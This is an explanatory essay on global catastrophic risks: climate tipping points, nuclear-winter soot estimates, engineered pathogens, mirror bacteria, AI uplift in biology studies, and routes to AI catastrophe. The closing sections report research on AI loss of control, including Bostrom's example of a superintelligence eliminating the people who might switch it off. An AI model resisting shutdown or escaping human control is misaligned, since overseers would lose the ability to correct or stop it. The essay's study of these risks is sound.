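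A loss of 14% would not by itself starve the world. Farmers feed about a third of all crop calories to animals, and the world stores grain equal to some 30% of a year's use, though China holds a large part of it. If people shared what was left, everyone could eat. But rich buyers outbid poor ones, so the same loss could make meat more expensive in Europe and leave families in the Sahel with nothing to eat. Famine could bring down civilisation only if losses were several times larger, lasted several years and coincided with a breakdown in trade. No study has shown that this is likely at 3 °C of warming, so it remains a conjecture, though the records of 1876 and 2010 make the breakdown in trade easy to believe.

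### Heat that the body cannot survive

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works only if the air can take up the moisture. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity and is measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade with unlimited water would die after several hours. The practical limit is lower. When Daniel Vecellio and colleagues put healthy young adults in a heated chamber, the volunteers' body temperatures began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air, and older people tolerate less heat.

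Weather stations on the Persian Gulf and in Pakistan have recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C for an hour or two at a time. Far more people die in ordinary heatwaves, which kill the old and the sick at much lower temperatures. The New Indian Express' *2026 to be one of four warmest years on record* (2026) reports a preliminary figure of more than 30,000 excess deaths from heatwaves, drought and wildfires in Europe in 2026.

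Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that some regions would start to exceed the 35 °C limit after about 7 °C of global warming, and that 11 to 12 °C would spread these conditions to the places where most people now live. The latter is about four times the warming UNEP projects for 2100. Air conditioning protects people who can pay for it, as long as they have electricity, but farm workers, livestock and wild animals have to be outdoors. Well before heat reaches the lethal limit, working outside could become unsafe for months of the year in large parts of South Asia and the Gulf. Even with 12 °C of warming, Canada, Siberia, Patagonia and the high plateaus would remain cool enough to live in, which is the main reason heat alone is unlikely to cause human extinction.

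### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate or an ecosystem changes in a self-sustaining way that is hard to reverse. The surface of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, stands up to 3 km above the sea, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air, which speeds up the melting. Past a certain point, the sheet would keep shrinking even if the climate stopped warming. The Amazon has a different feedback loop, in which losing trees dries the remaining forest because trees return rain to the air.

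David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such thresholds in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). Their estimates for five of the best-known cases were as follows.

| Part of the Earth system | Warming at which it tips: best estimate (range) | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1–2) | About 10 years |
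| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | About 10,000 years, at least 1,000 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | About 2,000 years, at least 500 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | About 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | About 50 years |

On current policies the world would pass the best estimates in the first three rows and enter the ranges in the other two. The ranges are wide because nobody has watched an ice sheet or an ocean current tip, so the thresholds come from models, ancient climates and expert judgement. Observations so far fit the lower end of the ranges. A 2025 review by many of the same scientists lowered the threshold for coral to 1.2 °C, which the world has already passed. Parts of the West Antarctic ice may have crossed their threshold too, according to UNEP's September report.

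The last column matters as much as the middle one. Huggel and colleagues note that losing both ice sheets would raise the sea by about 10 metres and threaten the homes of hundreds of millions to billions of people. If this took 1,000 years, the minimum for Greenland, the sea would rise by an average of a metre per century, a little over twice today's rate. London, Shanghai and Dhaka could not survive where they are now. Their people would have generations to move, though other countries might not let them in.

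Many climate scientists worry more about the Atlantic overturning circulation, because it could fail within a human lifetime. These currents carry warm water north and give north-western Europe its mild winters. A 2021 study for the OECD found that a shutdown combined with 2.5 °C of warming would remove about half of the land suitable for growing wheat and maize. That would come much closer to a global famine than anything in the harvest models above. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, judged in 2021 that an abrupt collapse before 2100 was unlikely, but only with medium confidence, and some later studies are more pessimistic.

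One system might also push another over its threshold. For instance, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic currents, and weaker currents shift the tropical rains that feed the Amazon. Timothy Lenton and colleagues have suggested that a worldwide cascade of this kind would be an existential threat to civilisation. The physical links are plausible, and modellers have simulated several of them. But Huggel and colleagues found that hardly anyone has studied what such changes would do to societies, so the claim that a cascade would end civilisation is still conjecture.

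### Pollinators, soil and fish

About three-quarters of the main crop types benefit from bees and other animal pollinators. Staple grains don't need them, because wind pollinates these crops or they pollinate themselves, so the figure overstates how much of the food supply depends on pollinators. If every pollinator vanished, total crop output would fall by roughly 5 to 8%. The loss would fall on fruit, vegetables and nuts, so people would have enough calories but too few vitamins. In a 2015 modelling study, Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated that losing all pollinators would cause 1.4 million extra deaths a year. Civilisation already withstands several causes of death that kill more people than that. Field studies have documented steep declines of wild insects in parts of Europe and North America, while the number of managed honeybee hives has grown worldwide. There are few data for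 much of the tropics.

Soil erosion is a slower problem. In 2020, Daniel Evans and colleagues compiled erosion measurements from around the world and found that 16% of conventionally farmed plots would lose their top 30 cm of soil within a century. Many of the others had far longer, and farmers can greatly slow or reverse the loss by planting cover crops or stopping ploughing. Nobody has been able to trace a study behind campaigners' long-standing claim that the world has only sixty harvests left. Eroded land still yields less and needs more fertiliser, which makes the food supply more vulnerable to other shocks.

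Some fisheries have already collapsed. Canada closed the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992 after the stock fell to about 1% of its former size. About 30,000 people lost their work, and more than thirty years later the cod have only partly recovered. Fleets now overexploit more than a third of the world's assessed stocks. A widely reported 2006 paper extrapolated the trend and projected that all stocks would collapse by 2048, but its lead author, Boris Worm, later worked with his critics and found that well-managed stocks were rebuilding. Fish supplies about 15% of humanity's animal protein, and farms now produce more fish than boats catch at sea. Losing the ocean's fish would be a disaster for coastal West Africa and the Pacific islands, where many people have no affordable substitute.

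### From shortage to political breakdown

Physical damage alone would not end civilisation by any of these routes, except perhaps in the models' most extreme scenarios. Most accounts of collapse also depend on governments making shortages worse by hoarding food, closing borders or fighting over rivers.

The evidence for this step is the weakest. Food prices rose sharply before the Arab uprisings of 2011, and a severe drought preceded the Syrian civil war, but historians of both give at least as much weight to repression and misrule. In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked for the judgement of eleven leading conflict scholars, deliberately chosen because they disagreed. On average, they thought climate had played some part in organised armed conflict within countries over the past century, but that other causes, such as poverty and weak states, mattered much more. They put the chance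 that climate would substantially raise the risk of such conflict at 13% with 2 °C of warming and 26% with 4 °C.

The risk researchers Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh assumed that people can usually withstand the crossing of a planetary boundary, and that disaster comes when the crossing coincides with a flawed institution, such as a supply chain with no slack. McLaughlin and Beck reply that it is wiser to assume from the start that institutions will be flawed, and more so as their task gets harder. The export bans during the COVID-19 pandemic support their view. But the governments that imposed those bans kept food moving throughout, and no state collapsed because of the pandemic.

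### The argument over the worst case

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, and proposed a research programme on how warming might cause one. They cited a study which found that IPCC reports mention warming above 3 °C much less often than its probability would justify. They also noted that about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, and that this number could reach 2 billion by 2070 if emissions and population both grow fast.

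Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither understate nor overstate such risks. They agreed that catastrophes deserve study, but denied that scientists had ignored high-end warming. They pointed out that a great many papers on climate impacts use emission scenarios that are now implausibly high. The most popular of these leads to 4–5 °C of warming by 2100, compared with UNEP's 2.8 °C. Burgess and colleagues also thought exaggeration could do harm, citing the coercive birth-control policies that followed the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s.

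Both sides can be right about the literature, since one counted temperatures in IPCC reports and the other counted scenarios in research papers. They disagree mainly about where the danger comes from. The century could be worse than expected if people emit more, the climate responds more strongly to emissions, or societies cope less well with the result. Burgess and colleagues have a strong case on emissions. Growth in greenhouse gas emissions slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

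The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C, with roughly a 5% chance of more than 5 °C. Even moderate emissions could therefore bring extreme warming. There are also signs that natural carbon uptake may be weakening. Land and sea have together absorbed about half of human carbon dioxide emissions, but uptake on land has hardly grown since about 2000. Miljö & Utveckling reports that, according to this year's boundary assessment, current models may overestimate how much more ecosystems can absorb. Hardly anyone has studied how societies fail under climate stress, so nobody can say with confidence that 3 °C of warming would not cause a catastrophe in Kemp's sense.

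Whether ecological decline could cause human extinction is a separate question, and the sceptics have the much stronger case on it. The most dramatic mechanism is a runaway greenhouse effect. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Normally a warmer planet also radiates more heat to space, which stops the warming. But an atmosphere thick with steam can radiate only about 280 watts per square metre. If a planet with such an atmosphere absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps heating until its oceans boil away, as probably happened on Venus.

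The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in 2012 that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to trigger a full runaway greenhouse effect, even in principle, but they acknowledged that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly and did not rule out a jump to a much warmer state. Mammals flourished about 50 million years ago, when the planet was at least 10 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the atmosphere contained more than 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide.

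People sometimes use "runaway" more loosely, for feedbacks that would add to the warming without boiling the seas. Thawing permafrost and a dying Amazon would probably add tenths of a degree each. Tapio Schneider and colleagues found a larger effect when they simulated the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans. The clouds broke up at about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, warming the planet by a further 8 °C. The simulation covered only one patch of cloud, and at the recent rise of about 3 ppm a year, carbon dioxide would take some 250 years to reach that level. Even so, results like this justify Kemp's call for research.

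The philosopher Toby Ord examined these mechanisms in *The Precipice* (2020) and found none that would plausibly kill everyone, though he still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He argued that even with 20 °C of warming, many coastal and highland areas would never become too hot for people. The researcher John Halstead also judged direct extinction very unlikely in his 2022 book-length report on climate change and humanity's long-term prospects. He thought most of the remaining danger lay in climate change's effects on politics, above all on the chance of war between great powers.

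Ancient mammals did not need farms, and today's warming is faster than any that geologists have identified in that period. These differences weaken the comparison more for civilisation than for the species. Humanity would go extinct only if no group anywhere could grow food, and a population of a few million in the far north would be enough to prevent that. Kemp and colleagues do not really dispute this. They worry about the death of a quarter of humanity, which could happen even if Ord and Halstead are right about survivors in cool places.

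### Could the loss of species do it without the climate?

Biodiversity loss and climate change share many human causes, but they would harm people in different ways. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), the ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza assessed which planetary boundaries could plausibly end civilisation if crossed. They included climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification but excluded biodiversity loss, knowing that this would make most conservation scientists uncomfortable.

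They argued that nobody had explained how extinctions would destroy civilisation. Losing every species would kill us, and losing 90% might, but nobody forecasts either. Losing half is conceivable, but even then, they pointed out, the number of species in any one place often stays about the same, because newcomers replace those that disappear. Experiments do show that small plots with fewer plant species grow less and hold fewer nutrients, but these effects are far too small to bring down a society. They regarded extinctions as a grave ethical loss but doubted that extinctions posed an existential risk.

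Counting species is a weak way to measure the danger, because people depend on ecosystems for rainfall, flood control, fertile soil and fish nurseries. An oil palm plantation does not replace a rainforest in these roles, however many weeds and rats move in. The British government considered such functions in a national security assessment of biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, published in January 2026. The assessment covered the Amazon and Congo rainforests, the boreal forests of Russia and Canada, the Himalayas, and the reefs and mangroves of South-East Asia. It judged that all of them are on a path to collapse, meaning the loss of their functions beyond repair. It saw a "realistic possibility" (a 40 to 50% chance in British intelligence usage) that South-East Asia's reefs and the boreal forests would begin to collapse from 2030, and the rainforests and mangroves from 2050.

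According to the assessment, food shortages, migration, new diseases and competition between states are likely to follow, and Britain, which imports about 40% of its food, would probably be unable to feed its people in a severe case. This is much graver than anything in Kareiva and Carranza, but the two hardly conflict, because security officials prepare for the reasonable worst case and ask whether their country would be in serious trouble. A country can be in serious trouble long before civilisation as a whole is. Their dates are also for the start of a collapse that could take decades, and the published document contains no modelling that outsiders could check. It is best read as an informed judgement that the risk is large enough and near enough to plan for.

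### Extinction and long decline

On the evidence so far, ecological decline is far more likely to make life worse for billions of people over a very long time than to end it for everyone. According to Anderson, UNEP's September report finds that "the collapse of habitability has already begun" on low-lying islands, where another 5 to 10 cm of sea-level rise by 2050 would double the flooding and turn more of the fresh water salty. Most of the malnutrition it projects would occur in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Central America, whose people have emitted relatively little. UNEP estimates that reversing one decade of warming at today's rate could take fifty years, and cooler temperatures would not bring back extinct species or melted ice.

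A decline of this kind can fail to meet the usual definitions of a catastrophe. Suppose that ecological damage killed 2 million people a year for 500 years. The total would be a billion deaths, but each year would be less than a third as deadly as the average year of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and none would come close to killing 10% of humanity. Most of the victims would be poor, and historians might struggle to date the catastrophe.

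An ecologically degraded world would still have people, with schools, laboratories and some chance of repairing the damage they had inherited. Extinction would remove that chance, which is why researchers who care most about the very long run rank climate change below hazards that have killed far fewer people. The distinction is not sharp, because a decline that no later generation reversed would also be existential under Bostrom's definition.

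## Why are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens rated more dangerous than natural hazards?

Nuclear weapons have killed perhaps 200,000 people in war. By the WHO's estimate, COVID-19 killed that many about every ten days in 2020 and 2021. Many researchers still rate nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens above any natural hazard, and their argument has three premises:

1. Humanity has survived natural hazards for some 200,000 years, which limits how dangerous they can be. It has had nuclear weapons only since 1945 and genetic engineering since the 1970s, too short a time to set a useful limit.
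2. Volcanoes and asteroids are no more destructive than they ever were, while technology keeps giving people new ways to do damage.
3. People can aim some technologies at whatever would hurt most, including the defences against them.

The short history of nuclear weapons gives little assurance that the danger is small, but it does not show that the danger is great. At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 in 34 every year, the world would still have had a 10% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since, so the record does not rule out even a risk that high. A nuclear war would also not necessarily cause human extinction.

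The claim that these technologies are growing more powerful fits biotechnology better than nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the world's stockpile at about 12,500 warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. But the decline may be ending. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that essentially all nuclear states are modernising or enlarging their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

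*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes economic models in which societies also spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to people while staying alive matters as much as ever. Health has taken a rising share of research spending, as these models predict. One of the models supports faster growth, since a society that gets rich sooner may spend fewer years in danger. But some health research, such as work on cancer drugs, does little to stop a pandemic, and UNDRR warns that those who govern risk are finding it harder to keep up with technology.

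The ability to aim a weapon also makes deterrence possible, which it is not for natural hazards such as asteroids. A government that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to launch its missiles, and one thinking of using a contagious disease has to consider the risk to its own population. Deterrence is much less effective against accidents, false alarms or the few groups that want mass death.

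### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites flammable material for kilometres around. If enough of the fires merge, they become a firestorm, a single blaze whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side. In 1945, a firestorm burned Hiroshima but not Nagasaki, which lies among hills.

Rain soon removes smoke from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise higher. Because the soot blocks some sunlight from reaching the ground, the land cools and rainfall declines. The extreme version of this is called a "nuclear winter".

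Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimates of the resulting famine in 2022. They modelled how six quantities of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. The five smaller quantities represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
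|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

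The last column is the number of people who would starve if everyone else received just enough food to live. It assumes that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals.

The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. With 5 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fall by about 7%, half the loss UNEP projects for 2050 if emissions are high. If people shared food evenly across the world, everyone could still eat normally. Even with 47 million tonnes, there would be enough for everyone to survive, provided nobody wasted food or fed crops to livestock. Assuming that all trade stops is pessimistic, but governments have banned exports over much smaller shocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a "limited" exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and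 finance far from the explosions, because these systems have so little spare capacity.

In the largest war modelled, crop calories fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years, and sharing food could not prevent mass starvation. Even so, the model does not produce extinction. Of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion that it uses, roughly a billion people would still have food after two years. Australia and New Zealand do better than most countries, though refugees would probably try to reach them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they expect it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

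### The dispute over soot

All of these figures depend on how much soot is assumed to reach the stratosphere, which is the most disputed step. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires themselves for a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it, and no nuclear winter followed. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, at roughly 9 to 13 km, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about how much soot would rise that high, rather than about what it would do to the climate once there.

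Alan Robock, a leading nuclear-winter researcher, and his colleagues objected that the simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team defended the wind speed and length of the simulation, reran it with other amounts of fuel, and agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research. They conceded that their fires had not become a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in the dense concrete cities of India and Pakistan.

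*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) partly reconciles the two results. In its simulations, fires that burn 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre have no effect on the global climate. A hundred simultaneous fires that burn 16 grams per square centimetre, and otherwise resemble past urban firestorms, put soot into the stratosphere and cool the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. The climate effect therefore depends heavily on what modern cities contain and how they burn, which nobody has measured well.

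Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests shape their judgement, because severe cooling would make even a successful first strike suicidal for the attacker. His suspicion is a reason to want independent checks, but it is not evidence of how high smoke rises, and one of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, produced the 2020 study that found cooling in some conditions.

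*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own and largely avoided choosing between the two sides. It found the most uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond to shortages, the first and last steps in the chain. It judged that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal, whereas some earlier studies had assumed all of it. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

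Newer simulations often do not settle the dispute over how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter study of a nuclear conflict on the border between Russia and Ukraine. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot falls in the southern hemisphere. But the simulation begins with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it cannot show whether that much would get there.

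### Accidents and close calls

A nuclear war could start by accident. According to Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, a Lancet commission on global threats to health counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one from exploding. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm.

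The 43 incidents differed enormously in how close they came to disaster, so they can't be treated as 43 equal chances of catastrophe. When an officer dismisses a false alarm, that is evidence both that the checks are needed and that they work. The true number of incidents is probably higher, though, because several nuclear states have disclosed very little about their own accidents.

### What design could change in a pathogen

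Natural selection often works against strains that kill too quickly to spread. A designer would not be selecting for reproductive success, so could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. A deliberate release could also start many outbreaks at once, giving remote communities less warning. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite two scenarios for the collapse of civilisation. In "wildfire", one or more diseases spread so fast that food, power and policing break down. In "stealth", an infection with a long symptomless period reaches most of humanity before anyone understands what it is.

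However, a designed virus would keep evolving after its release and could become less deadly as it spread, as the myxoma virus did among Australia's rabbits. Its makers could not reliably predict how it would behave in billions of people. Isolated populations and countries that closed their borders early would still be better protected. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who have estimated the risk, thought an engineered pathogen was extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, but they did not rule it out.

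Most of the concern is about how the risks are changing. In a large forecasting tournament that Clancy discusses, the median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) thought a natural pathogen was more likely than an engineered one to kill over 1% of humanity by 2030, but that an engineered pathogen was slightly more likely to do so by 2100.

### Weapons programmes and laboratory accidents

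Several states have tried to turn disease into a weapon. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. According to defectors, it produced smallpox virus by the tonne. This suggests that a government may develop a weapon even if it might infect its own people, although the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war.

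Small groups have found it hard to make effective biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, had both money and trained scientists, but nobody is known to have fallen ill when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. It did kill people in 1995, using the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon. Clancy cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been skill, whereas the main obstacle to nuclear terrorism has been getting the materials. Insiders may already have the skill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

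Dangerous microbes can also escape by accident. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in their laboratories, and those infected in Beijing passed it to others. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains that had disappeared in the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, and the 1977 influenza was mild, so these accidents are a poor guide to how bad an escape could be.

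### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of some of the parts.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses and other organisms that prey on bacteria. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium would escape both, spread through soil and water, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. An ordinary pathogen usually threatens a limited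 range of hosts, so if the scientists are right, a mirror bacterium would be much more dangerous than any known pathogen.

The fear of mirror bacteria rests on theory and on experiments with individual mirror molecules. A mirror bacterium might starve because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, though the scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that engineers could help it use others. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror molecules, has argued that mirror life is a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could delay useful drugs. The two positions are compatible if a ban covers whole cells but not individual molecules. Because mirror bacteria do not exist, banning them now would give up little, which is not true of most dangerous technologies.

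### Where did COVID-19 come from?

COVID-19 may already have been a technological disaster. People may have caught the virus from wild animals, perhaps at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the early cases clustered. Or a researcher may instead have caught an unaltered bat virus while collecting or studying it, or a virus may have escaped after scientists modified it. An animal origin would make COVID-19 a natural pandemic, and a modified virus would make it an engineered one. An unaltered virus caught during research fits neither category well, because the pathogen would be natural but research would have caused the outbreak.

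The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus that causes COVID-19 came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. One member of the group resigned, and three others asked the WHO to remove their names from the report.

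Intelligence agencies also disagree about where the covid-19 virus came from. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the US Department of Energy and the CIA do so with low confidence. In 2023, four other American agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal source, also with low confidence. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had estimated in 2020 that a laboratory accident was 80 to 95% likely. Most of the American agencies thought the virus had not been genetically engineered, and all of them judged that it was not a weapon.

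The published scientific evidence favours an animal origin for the virus that causes COVID-19, but records that could change that conclusion are missing. If the virus did come from a laboratory, biological research had contributed to some 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and it would be wrong to say that technological hazards other than nuclear weapons have killed hardly anyone.

### Does AI make this work easier?

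If a lack of skill has been the main barrier, a system that can teach skills might lower it. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, score very well on written tests. On one set of questions about solving practical virology problems, a leading model from early 2025 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that represented the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed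 the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

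The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the danger today, because models have improved. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case. But the trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could overstate what a beginner would achieve alone.

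Tests of planning have produced larger effects. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that beginners using LLMs were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

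Trained scientists may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that an AI model had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the roughly 300 designs they tested worked. They had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's training data. Experts had to choose the designs and test them in the laboratory, so the result is better evidence of what a skilled team could do than of what a lone amateur could.

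## How could AI cause a global catastrophe, and how strong is the evidence?

Researchers describe three broad ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. People could use AI deliberately to do harm, for example to help them make a pathogen. Essential services could fail because the AI running them fails. Or AI systems could act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop, which researchers call loss of control. No AI system has yet caused deaths on the scale of a pandemic or a war, so the case for each route rests on limited real incidents, laboratory experiments, and reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

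### Misuse, infrastructure failure and loss of control

Apart from pathogens, the main worry about deliberate misuse of AI is cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses, which indicate that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in cyberattacks. To become a global catastrophe, such an attack would have to disable essential services in many countries for months. The best-known attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in 2015, cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. A government might also use AI to watch and police its population so thoroughly that nobody could remove that government from power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI could replace many of them. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it became worldwide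 and permanent.

Infrastructure can fail without anyone meaning harm. Electricity, communications, transport and finance depend on one another, so a fault in one can spread to the rest. In Italy in 2003, failing power stations knocked out communications equipment that helped to control other power stations, which then failed too. AI could add a shared weakness. Bengio and colleagues point out that if thousands of firms use agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on the same model, the agents may all make the same mistake at once. An ordinary software fault had a similar effect in July 2024, when a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Most services were back within days. People can usually repair shared faults like this while the machines still respond to instructions.

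Loss of control is the hardest of the three to define. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, just as a driver who skids on ice loses control of the car although nobody else has taken the wheel. The routes can also overlap. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous system.

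### One decisive event or many smaller harms

Most writing about AI and extinction describes a single decisive event. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) has the goal of making paperclips. It gets rid of the people who might switch it off and turns everything it can reach, including their bodies, into paperclips. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with a slower, accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

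Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer trust official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

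One objection is that humanity recovered after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because it reached almost every country and caused widespread disruption, yet the world economy was growing again in 2021. The scenario also depends heavily on its trigger, since simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

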